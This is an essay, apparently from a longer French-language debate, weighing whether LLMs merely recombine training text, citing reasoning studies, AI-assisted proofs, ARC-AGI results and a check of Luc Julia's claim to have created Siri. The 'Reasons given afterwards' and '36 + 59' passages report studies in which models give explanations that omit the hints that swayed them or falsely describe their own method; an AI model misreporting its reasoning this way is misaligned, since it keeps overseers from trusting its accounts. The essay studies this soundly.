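The philosopher Anne Alombert argues in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (La Vie des idées, 11 February 2025) that LLMs compute the most probable expressions from averages of past ones and so eliminate whatever is singular or new. Since culture renews itself through departures from the norm, she fears that it will become sterile, especially once models train on text generated by other models.

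However, probable words can add up to a very improbable text. If each of a hundred words had one chance in two of being chosen, the whole passage had about one chance in 10^30. So a model that predicts likely words need not produce common sentences. Alombert's claim about uniformity has better support. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an LLM. Readers found the assisted stories better on average, but these stories were also more alike. This fits Alombert's claim, though it concerns how people use the models more than what a model can write.

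Her main point is that we should ask what automatic writing does to our own minds, not whether machines can think. She cites Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which an Egyptian king warns that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memory. She argues that people who use chatbots hand over expression as well as memory. She returned to Plato in *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (La Grande Conversation, 2026). Her question would matter just as much if the machines were truly intelligent, because people might then stop writing for themselves even sooner.

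### Bananas and biology

In *Will AI solve biology?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette criticises forecasts that AI will soon solve most problems in biology. He finds two fallacies in a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. One is that because AI has been getting smarter, it will soon exceed people everywhere. The other is that because AI has solved problems everyone thought it couldn't, it will solve them all.

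Brette replies that AI's breakthroughs came in formal domains such as games, code and mathematics, where rules define the whole world. The laws of biology are only rough human models of a world that nobody designed, so learning something new about living things requires studying them. He is right that we learn very little about Alzheimer's disease from a victory at Go. But AI has also progressed outside formal domains, including in conversation. LLMs write decent letters of condolence, although no rule book defines a good one. The objection also concerns the range of AI's abilities rather than whether they are real, since a machine might understand algebra perfectly and still be useless in a laboratory.

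Brette discusses understanding in other posts. An LLM asked what colour a banana is will answer "yellow", but it has never seen, smelled or tasted one. Inside the computer the word is a number, and programmers could give every word a different number without any user noticing. He argues that the numbers are therefore not about anything in particular, and that an experience has to be about something. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

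The word "banana" is arbitrary too, and French uses "banane" instead. A word's connections to other words and to things tie it to the fruit, and many current models can also pick out the banana in a photograph. Brette could answer that a photograph reaches the model as more numbers. But the eye sends the brain only electrical pulses, so he has to explain what pulses have that numbers lack. He notes that many people would answer that what's missing is a body that interacts with the world, and adds that even a body might not be enough.

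He admits that he doesn't know what consciousness requires, but he thinks we can still rule some things out. For example, nobody believes that his finger and two coins in a Roman fountain together form a conscious being. He is "fairly confident" that LLMs aren't conscious either. He adds that chatbots have no bearing on Searle's argument, because Searle had already assumed a program that talks perfectly. He is right, which is why better chatbots will never settle whether they have an inner life.

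### Giraud's defence of the machines

Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher better known in France as the YouTuber Monsieur Phi, answered the critics at length in *La Parole aux machines* (2025), which names Julia among its targets. The book opens by arguing that humans have lost their monopoly on language. Anselin (2026) reviews it favourably, with reservations, in *Robots parleurs*.

Giraud argues that LLMs do more than recombine text because they build internal representations, patterns that vary with some feature of the world as certain neurons in a brain do. For example, a model that learned only from written chess games came to track which piece stands on which square. He also points out that it is hard to prove a model can't do something, because one good prompt is enough to reveal an ability and nobody can try every prompt.

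Giraud is a functionalist about inner life. He says that Searle looks at the man, who is only one part of the system, when the understanding would belong to the whole. Searle's story of the man who memorises the book was meant to block this reply, so Giraud has to say, as McCarthy does, that a process in someone's head may understand what that person doesn't.

Giraud also accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of a "motte-and-bailey" fallacy, which means retreating from a bold claim to one that is easier to defend. They first announce that no machine will ever do some particular task, and when one does it, they fall back on a difference that nobody can describe. Longo is open to this charge if he gives up the point about proofs and keeps only the one about risk. Searle isn't, because he assumed a perfect performance from the start.

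Anselin accepts that LLMs rival humans if speaking means producing coherent text in conversation. He finds the answer less clear if speaking also requires an intention, lived experience and a place in social life. He cites Boisseau's warning about a "metonymical trap", in which we credit the machine with an intelligence that lies in what we do with its output. The warning applies well to a horoscope, whose reader supplies most of the meaning, but much less well to a program that repairs a fault in a company's website overnight, because the site works before anyone has looked at the result.

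Raphaël Enthoven, a philosopher whom Giraud also criticises, took part in a test of an AI's philosophy essay. In an interview with Gilbert, the person who graded the essay asked why someone who believes that everything is matter would say AI can never be conscious. One possible answer, found in Searle's work, is that the kind of matter may count. Searle said that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But simulated addition gives real sums, so anyone making this argument still has to show that understanding is more like rain than like addition.

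Some French researchers take a middle position. Yann LeCun, who has long doubted that LLMs will lead to human-level AI, wrote in 2022 with the philosopher Jacob Browning that such systems have a shallow understanding, because much of what people know is never put into words. LeCun therefore treats understanding as a matter of degree, whereas Searle says a computer has none. The sociologist Franck Cochoy went further in the online review AOC in June 2025, contesting the refusal to credit AI with an intelligence like ours. In *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?*, Bonanni (2025) answered him with an open letter accusing the social sciences of doing AI's marketing.

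### Which sense each author needs

Andler's argument that AI isn't really intelligent depends on its having no inner life and, above all, nothing to lose. He also calls AI an ersatz, a substitute that works differently from us, but that difference wouldn't rule out intelligence in a machine if things mattered to it.

Dessalles's argument requires both that the machine works by a different process from human intelligence and that this difference leaves it unable to do some things. Without the second premise, he would only have described another way of being intelligent. His phrase "zombie AI" suggests that the machine lacks conscious experience, but his argument never relies on that.

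Julia's argument depends on the claim that machines only recombine what they were taught, in a sense of "recombine" narrow enough to exclude human work. His comparison of networks with brains is about process and doesn't show that a machine can't create. Machines' lack of an inner life wouldn't show this either, since a machine without one could still produce work that nobody had taught it. His argument is therefore the most vulnerable of the three authors' to evidence about what current systems can do.

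## Could a system that only imitates do what current AI does?

If, as Julia argues, machines only recombine what people have taught them, they should do worse the less a task resembles their training text, and they should never produce a result that nobody had before. The claims that AI works by a different process from ours or has no inner life don't lead to similar predictions, so performance is weaker evidence for or against them.

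R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found a clear case of the first pattern in 2023. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, so anyone who has learned it can decode nonsense as easily as a proverb. GPT-4 got 51% right when the hidden sentence was likely and only 13% when it was unlikely, so it was evidently relying in part on what people usually write. A year later the team tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did much better but still found likely sentences easier.

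Andler and Khamassi describe the same weakness in the systems of 2025. They write that these systems cannot do tasks that are too far from a large enough set of examples in the training text, and that such tasks are common. They credit the argument to François Chollet, a French AI researcher who later built tests for it.

It is hard to say how far from the training text is too far, though, because a question that looks original may still resemble a hundred others on some forum. The second prediction is easier to check, because if nobody had proved a theorem before, its proof was not in the training text.

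### Disks and boats

Andler and Khamassi also doubt that reasoning models reason. They report the view that these models only "tell" a piece of reasoning and arrive at the answer some other way. They support this by citing *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In another puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involved jumping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The team compared models that reason at length with similar ones that answer directly, such as R1 and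 V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, the models that answered directly did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds solved none of the large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models could handle roughly seven disks and almost always failed by ten. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce the 31 moves for five disks, yet it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks, while river crossings of that size are rarer online, so this contrast fits the recombination explanation well.

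The collapse itself fits it less well, because a small and constant rate of slips would produce one too. This is how often a model would solve the whole tower if it got 99%, or 99.9%, of its moves right:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The Apple team also put the full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The team took this as a sign that the models cannot reliably follow logical steps. Slips would also explain this result, since someone who goes wrong at move 400 may know the method well. But slips don't explain why the models wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, although they had room for more.

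Alex Lawsen replied within days in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. He objected that long solutions ran into limits on how much a model can output, and that models did far better when they could write a short program to print the moves. He also correctly pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. If the boat holds three, no more than five pairs can get across under the rules, and the Apple team had tested six and more. Lawsen later described the comment, which contained some mistakes, as a joke that got out of hand.

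In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain repeated two of the puzzles and found that each side was partly right. They let models work through the Tower of Hanoi in short stretches, which mostly removes the problem of output limits, and the models still went wrong at around eight disks. But when the team used only river crossings that have a solution, the models got more than a hundred pairs across.

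In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small, older model solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They gave it the rule for choosing a move, asked for one move at a time, and took a vote among several answers. The model could therefore carry out every step, and the earlier failures came largely from the difficulty of avoiding mistakes over a very long sequence. Bookkeepers also make mistakes in long calculations, which is why a colleague checks their sums.

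The Apple study also fits poorly with the view that the written steps have nothing to do with the answer. The models that wrote out steps did better on the medium puzzles, and there would be no obvious reason for that if the steps were unrelated to the answer.

### Reasons given afterwards

Other studies support that view better. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave LLMs multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always A. The models began to favour A, and wrote plausible explanations for choosing it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into the questions they gave reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

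These results show that a model's written reasoning can't be relied on as a full record of how it reached its answer, but they don't show that the model never reasons. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to choose the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by the quality of the knit, and nearly all of them denied that position had played a part when the experimenters suggested it. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did, but they could presumably still reason, for example when working out their change.

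A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models hints that took some work to use, and the models did that work in writing. A long proof is much more like these harder hints than like "the answer is C".

### Texas, rabbits and 36 + 59

Researchers can also look inside a model. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable copy of the network, with units that respond to recognisable things such as Texas or a particular rhyme. Then they turned some of these units up or down in the original model and observed how its output changed.

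Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units inside the model that represent Texas became active first and then led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced Texas with California at this intermediate stage, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a sentence linking Dallas to Austin, there would have been no Texas step to replace, so it was making an inference, though a very short one.

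In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line, which then ended with "a starving rabbit". When researchers suppressed those units, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. An LLM outputs one word at a time, as Longo and Alombert stress, but here the model had selected the last word in advance and chose the earlier words to lead up to it.

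The sum 36 + 59 gave a more mixed result. One path through the network estimated the rough total, and another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. The model had calculated the answer, but when asked how, it falsely claimed to have used the method children learn at school, carrying the 1.

That supports Andler's view that AI reaches our results by other means, and it counts against the view that AI only repeats. However, the examples are few, and the researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study therefore shows that a language model can infer and plan, but not how often it does.

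### Seventeen million lines

The best evidence on the second prediction comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the conjecture but had made progress on a related problem.

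On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There was no readable version, and Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they had to establish four things:

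- experts had vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis, so it means what mathematicians mean by it;
- the code compiles, which dozens of people had confirmed;
- the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement;
- several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

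Longo's claim that readers supply all the meaning of generated sentences cannot apply to this proof, because at first it had practically no readers.

Alpöge did a good part of the work, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length his account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a comparable situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example, meant for specialists, concerns the length of a chain of constructions known as theta lifts, which the argument uses. Claude suggested √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and he says there were tens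 of such moments.

He works for the company that makes Claude, so he has a reason to praise it. But mathematicians don't lightly give away credit for the most famous problem in their field.

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called the result amazing but thought people were misreading it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician steered it for months. He adds that the mathematician and the AI depended on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines, written over the years by hundreds of people or more, and that medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which used brute force that did not carry over to much else.

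He is right that this was joint work, and he may be right about medicine. But the recombination thesis holds here only if the guide supplied everything that was new, and by Alpöge's account the guide didn't.

The comparison with Deep Blue doesn't work either. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, and Deep Blue could list them all and examine about 200 million positions a second. A proof has no such list of possible next ideas. Even if each line of the short version had offered only two choices, the number of possible proofs would have nearly 23,000 digits. Lean helps a great deal by rejecting wrong steps, but something still has to propose steps worth checking.

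Julia could answer that the proof recombines existing work, and in a broad sense it does. Alpöge says that it derives from an earlier argument by Stepanov, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But human proofs also recombine existing work in this sense, and this one settled a question mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years, so calling it recombination is no longer much of a criticism.

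Nobody fully understands the proof yet. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of several AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Lean can't check whether anything understood the proof while producing it.

A human attempt, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, came out on the same day. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. This is a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion, since no one could have written about those errors before the draft was public.

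### Against the textbooks

Most mathematicians already believed that Riemann was right. A result from October 2026 is more telling in one respect, because it contradicted what experts had long assumed.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The known methods took about n² steps, and computer scientists worked on the assumption that no method could get the exponent below 2, which they called the 3SUM hypothesis. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network, where the exponent was 3. Many other results depended on these two hypotheses. An internal Anthropic model then produced a proof that both were false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof, and their published version has exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

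The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring overheads. But researchers had repeatedly written that the hypotheses were probably true, and the system was trained on their work. If it could only repeat the prevailing view, it would have defended the hypotheses.

In late November, Anthropic announced a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI announced another a few hours later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the conjecture concerns square tables of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc, and the permanent is the same with a plus sign, ad + bc. For a table with thirty rows, each is a sum of about 2.7 × 10^32 terms. A shortcut that students learn gives the determinant in tens of thousands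 of steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and both proofs, which the proof checker Lean has checked, show that he was right. Because two companies produced proofs almost simultaneously, the ability to do so probably doesn't depend on one gifted mathematician's way of working with one model.

Andler can accept all of these proofs without changing his mind, because a conjecture is about the purest example of what he calls a problem. The proofs also don't show whether the systems work as mathematicians do, and nobody would take proving a theorem as a sign of consciousness.

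### Thirty shirts

Critics can counter such feats with examples of very stupid mistakes. Andler and Khamassi give two. When asked how long thirty shirts take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, ChatGPT answered thirty hours. The other example comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT for the name of the only daughter of Laura's mother, and it couldn't give it.

The leading models of 2026 answer both questions correctly, as well as versions with towels or somebody else's mother. Andler and Khamassi also propose a harder question. Can a man who is 1.90 m tall and weighs 120 kg carry a solid wooden table for eight by himself, with a pot holding ten litres of water on top? They think answering it requires some bodily experience of lifting things, because strength isn't enough if the table tips. Current models usually answer no and mention the tipping, although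 they have never lifted anything and have only learned from text by people who have.

Andler and Khamassi say that LLMs make mistakes no competent person would make. That is true of the mistake about Laura, but not of the one about the shirts. In 2005 the psychologist Shane Frederick published the results of a three-question test taken by 3,428 people, most of them American university students. One question asked how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5. Many people say 100 minutes, though the answer is 5. A third got all three questions wrong.

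Their more interesting argument is that a high score on a difficult exam tells us less about how an LLM will do on untested tasks than it would for a person. We expect a person who solves hard problems to manage easy ones, and we are mostly right, but the same expectation is unreliable for LLMs. This is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with their accounts. It supports the claim that LLMs work differently from us, but it can't show that they only repeat, because a machine could really reason and still have gaps where we have none.

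Andler and Khamassi also estimate that LLMs are wrong about 20% of the time, but stress that the rate varies widely with the model, the field and the task. They give no source for the figure, and an average is not very informative when the rate varies this much. For example, a system that errs 1% of the time on half its tasks and 39% of the time on the other half averages 20%, but hardly any of its users would see that rate.

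In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had completed an estimated 46% of the tasks in its own research that would take a person two to four hours. The agents worked without help, and the figure was for October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The agents still fail at many things, but less often than before, so a list of things LLMs can't do should say when it was written.

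### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the most direct attempt to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small video games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a test of whether AI agents can adapt on the fly to an environment they have never seen.

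*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the December 2026 contest solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles in the second version, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. In the contest for the third version, the best entry got 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which uses agents built on an LLM with no internet connection. For the grids, several agents write and test small programs that might express the rule, and another component inspects and revises the results. For the games, an agent tries a few actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The model's weights don't change in response to the test games, so whatever it learns about a game is in its notes and the text it is processing. Dessalles complained in 2019 that networks did all their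 learning in advance, but this system does much of its learning while working on a task.

The notes matter a great deal. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at these simple games, even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. No leading model on the official table had got past the first level of one of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard set-up did not keep the model's earlier reasoning as it played. Once the company turned on settings that keep this reasoning and condense a long history, the model finished all six levels of that game.

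The next model's score also depended on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports 99.9% for the same model with an adapter for the provider's own software. Either score is fair to cite if the set-up is stated. The lower one may reflect poor memory rather than poor reasoning, which is how we would explain the mistakes of a person who kept forgetting what they were doing.

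These results go against the first prediction, but less decisively than the proofs go against the second. Although the puzzles are new, this type of puzzle has been public for years, so developers can train their systems on thousands of similar ones. The games are a better test for now because they are more recent and more varied.

ARC Prize also holds that real intelligence solves problems efficiently, and machines look worse by that measure. The computing for GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% score cost $26,000. If Julia defined intelligence by how little a learner needs, as his comparison between children and machines suggests he might, he should cite that cost.

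### Who picks the problem?

Riemann posed his problem in 1859 and Valiant his in 1979, and the hypotheses about lists and networks also came from people. Andler and Khamassi regard finding a problem as a neglected part of intelligence, which means guessing that there is a new and interesting question to ask and seeing how it differs from the old ones. AI has achieved much less in finding problems.

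It has achieved something, though, because a long proof contains many smaller problems, such as which lemma to try next or how long a chain should be, and Claude decided some of these. Players of Chollet's games are told neither the rules nor the goal, so they have to work out what counts as winning. But the designers had chosen a goal in advance, whereas nobody had prepared a solution to Paul's quarrel over the old aunt.

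Andler and Khamassi describe a robotics case in which a machine had to choose its own route. A maze has its exit in the north, but the only way to reach it starts with a long detour south. If the engineers reward robots for getting closer to the exit, they penalise every robot that sets off in the right direction, and none gets out. If they add a bonus for going somewhere new, some robots explore the south and eventually find the way round. Yann LeCun has proposed building a similar kind of curiosity into future AI. The bonus is a simple formula, so a machine can evidently choose what to explore without any very mysterious inner process, although in this case the engineers had decided that the robots should look for the exit.

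Andler and Khamassi admit that the ability to find good problems would be hard to test. Producing questions at random is easy, and nearly all of them are worthless. But Andler and Khamassi don't consider how little intelligence it may take to produce a good one. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that made conjectures about networks. It compared numerical properties of many examples and discarded conjectures that were false or too obvious. One that remained was that the average number of steps between two points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. Fan Chung, a leading expert in the field, found this interesting enough to work on and published a proof in 1988.

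Nobody thinks Graffiti was intelligent, but it posed at least one good problem decades before ChatGPT. A single good question therefore can't be the mark of intelligence that Andler and Khamassi are looking for. They could ask for more, such as a system that keeps raising questions in different fields and can explain why each is worth a year of work. Current models will write such explanations on request, so the harder test is whether mathematicians who didn't know where a question came from would choose to spend a year on it.

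## Is Luc Julia a creator of Siri, and was he right about AI before the Senate?

On 18 June 2025 the economic affairs committee of the French Senate heard Luc Julia, the only witness on its agenda that morning. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) describes him as "concepteur de l'assistant vocal Siri" (designer of the voice assistant Siri), a specialist in AI and Renault's scientific director. The same senators had considered a bill on planning law and housing the day before. Most of them presumably had no way of checking what an engineer told them about neural networks, so the description of his credentials mattered a good deal.

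Later that summer Thibaut Giraud published a long video about the hearing on his YouTube channel, Monsieur Phi. He titled it an autopsy of a big load of nonsense and accused Julia of serious errors about AI. Critics also questioned whether Julia had really created Siri. The newspaper Libération investigated in August and found the criticisms partly exaggerated. Julia had been saying for years before the dispute that he and the engineer Adam Cheyer designed Siri's ancestor, which they called the Assistant, in California in the late 1990s.

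Whether Luc Julia created Siri is a separate question from whether he is right about AI, because even Siri's sole inventor could be wrong about ChatGPT.

### Maps, flights and patents

SRI International is a non-profit research institute in Menlo Park, California. In the 1990s Cheyer worked there on the Open Agent Architecture, a way of making many small programs work together. A central program receives a request, splits it into parts, and passes each part to a program registered as able to handle it. One program might turn speech into text, another interpret the sentence, and a third look up hotels.

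In 1995 Cheyer and Julia published *Multimodal Maps*, a paper about a travel planner built in this way. Users could speak, write and draw on the map, so someone could circle a district and ask aloud for the hotels in it. The software had to combine the location from the drawing with the request from the speech. Two years later Julia was the first author of a paper on asking for flight information by voice over the web. He also founded SRI's Computer Human Interaction Center, according to Le Cercle des économistes' *Luc Julia*, a speaker's biography from his time at Samsung.

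The best evidence for his part in Siri's prehistory is a group of three American patents. SRI applied for them around 1999 and 2000 and received them in 2003 and 2004. They name four inventors: Christine Halverson, Luc Julia, Dimitris Voutsas and Adam Cheyer. The method goes roughly like this:

1. A person speaks a request into a device, for example for a film with a particular actor.
2. A computer, which may be elsewhere on the network, interprets the request and turns it into a database query.
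3. If something is missing or ambiguous, the system asks the person for more, possibly by showing a menu on a screen.
4. It completes the query, finds the information and sends it back.

The patents support Julia's claim to have helped invent an assistant of the same general kind as Siri, about ten years before Siri came out and with one of its future founders. They don't show how much each of the four inventors contributed, or how much of their work survived in Siri. Cheyer has traced the idea back further, to prototypes he began building at SRI in 1993.

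### From SRI to the iPhone

Julia left SRI around the end of the decade and started companies of his own, including Orb Networks, which let people play media from their home computer while they were elsewhere. Most of the work that led directly to Siri happened after he left SRI.

| Date | Event | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | *Multimodal Maps* paper | Cheyer and Julia |
| 1999–2000 | SRI's patent applications on finding information by voice | Halverson, Julia, Voutsas and Cheyer |
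| from 2003 | CALO, a large military-funded assistant project led by SRI | Cheyer as chief architect |
| 2007 | Founding of Siri Inc. | Dag Kittlaus, Cheyer and Tom Gruber, with Didier Guzzoni as chief scientist |
| February 2010 | Siri appears as an iPhone app | Siri Inc. |
| April 2010 | Apple buys the company | |
| October 2011 | Apple releases Siri as part of the iPhone 4S | |
| late 2011–2012 | Julia is a director at Apple, working on Siri | |
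| 2012 | Julia moves to Samsung and Bill Stasior takes over Siri | |

In 2008, Guzzoni finished a doctoral thesis in Switzerland on Active, a platform for building intelligent applications. Work like this is a much closer ancestor of Siri than the maps of 1995.

In January 2010, Siri Inc. filed the first application in a later patent family, for its "intelligent automated assistant". The resulting patent names eight inventors, including Gruber, Cheyer, Kittlaus and Guzzoni, but not Julia. His absence is unsurprising, since he didn't work for the company. But it would be odd for someone who co-created the product in the ordinary sense to be missing from its main patent.

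Julia spent less than a year at Apple. Siri already had a name, a voice and users when he arrived, so he can't have helped to create it there, although he may well have improved it. He also wasn't in sole charge of it. A director at Apple ranks below a vice-president, and Cheyer was a director of engineering in the iPhone group in the same period. Scott Forstall, who ran all the iPhone's software, had overall responsibility for Siri until late 2012.

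### Which title fits?

Organisers, agencies and journalists have introduced Julia in very different ways. Daphni's *Luc Julia*, a podcast page from a French investment firm, makes the largest claim, calling him "a co-founder of Siri alongside Adam Cheyer". The record doesn't support this, since Siri Inc.'s founders are known and he was busy elsewhere when they started it. The same page credits Siri with going from nothing to 500 million users within a year, which can't be right either. In its financial year 2012, which began just before the iPhone 4S came out, Apple sold about 125 million iPhones and 58 million iPads, and many of those were older models without Siri.

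Julia's most common title is "co-creator of Siri". Infoshare's *Luc Julia* uses it for a technology conference, and Thinkers50's *Luc Julia* uses it for a ranking of management thinkers. The title is true if "Siri" covers the whole line of assistants that Cheyer worked on from the 1990s, but not if it means the app that Siri Inc. released and Apple bought. Nearly everyone who hears the name thinks of the voice in the phone, so the title is misleading, though it has some basis.

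AI Accelerator Institute's *Luc Julia* makes a further error by saying he co-created Siri "at Apple", which combines his SRI work in the 1990s with his 2011 job at Apple and is accurate for neither. Colombain called him one of Siri's fathers, which can't really be checked, and also one of its inventors, which is about as defensible as "co-creator", for the same reason. *Luc Julia* from CECE, a trade body for construction equipment makers, more modestly calls him "one of the designers", but its headline under his name is "Co-creator of Siri".

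The Senate's word "concepteur" could mean the designer of Siri or one of several, because French leaves out the article in a phrase like this. A senator reading the agenda quickly would probably have taken it to mean the sole designer.

The claim that Julia "directed Siri at Apple" is well supported, as long as it isn't read to mean that he directed Siri's creation. It omits how briefly he held the job, but such omissions are common in CVs.

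Speakout UK's *Luc Julia*, a speakers' agency page, carries a glowing recommendation signed "Adam, Co-founder of Siri", who must be Adam Cheyer. Cheyer praises Julia's doctorate in user interfaces, how fast he writes code, and his talent for setting goals that a team thinks impossible until it reaches them. Cheyer worked with Julia for years, so this is valuable testimony about him as an engineer. But the recommendation doesn't mention what Julia did for Siri, and it was the agency, not Cheyer, that called him "one of the masterminds".

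An accurate introduction would describe Julia as something like "co-inventor of forerunners of Siri at SRI, and later a director of Siri at Apple" rather than "co-creator of Siri". That is still an impressive career, and saying he had nothing to do with Siri would be less accurate than most of his introductions are.

### A part in Nuance?

According to the biographies from Le Cercle des économistes and Infoshare, Julia was also "involved in the creation" of Nuance Communications, a speech recognition company, while doing research at SRI. AI Accelerator Institute says he took part in the company's launch.

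Nuance did come out of SRI. Members of the institute's speech laboratory set it up as a separate company in 1994, at first under another name, with Ron Croen as chief executive and the speech researcher Michael Cohen among the founders. Julia could have helped, because he arrived at SRI around then and later worked with people from the speech laboratory, for instance on the flight information system. But the usual lists of founders don't include him, so it would be wrong to call him a "co-founder of Nuance", as Daphni called him a co-founder of Siri. The claim that he was "involved in" Nuance is too vague to confirm or refute, because it could mean anything from designing the first product to testing a colleague's demonstration.

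The biographies also call Nuance "now the world leader in speech recognition". A competitor called ScanSoft bought the original company in 2005 and took its name, and Microsoft bought the combined business in 2022. Nuance's technology did handle speech recognition in Siri's early years, so that part and the rest of the product came from the same institute.

### Sixty-four per cent

Julia was right to warn the public that chatbots state falsehoods with confidence. Politicians who didn't know this in 2025 needed to hear it. But the numbers he attaches to the warning come from tests that measured something narrower.

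Julia has often said that ChatGPT's answers are relevant 64% of the time, citing a university in Hong Kong. The study, a broad evaluation of ChatGPT published in February 2023 by Yejin Bang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found an average accuracy of 63.41% across ten kinds of reasoning. This was a score on reasoning puzzles, not a measure of how often ordinary users got a relevant answer. ChatGPT solved all thirty letter puzzles, which were of the same type as Dessalles's abc and abd, but only 8 of 30 questions that required combining facts from different texts. Some of that variation could be luck, since a system that would get 63% right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 46% to 80% on a single set of thirty questions.

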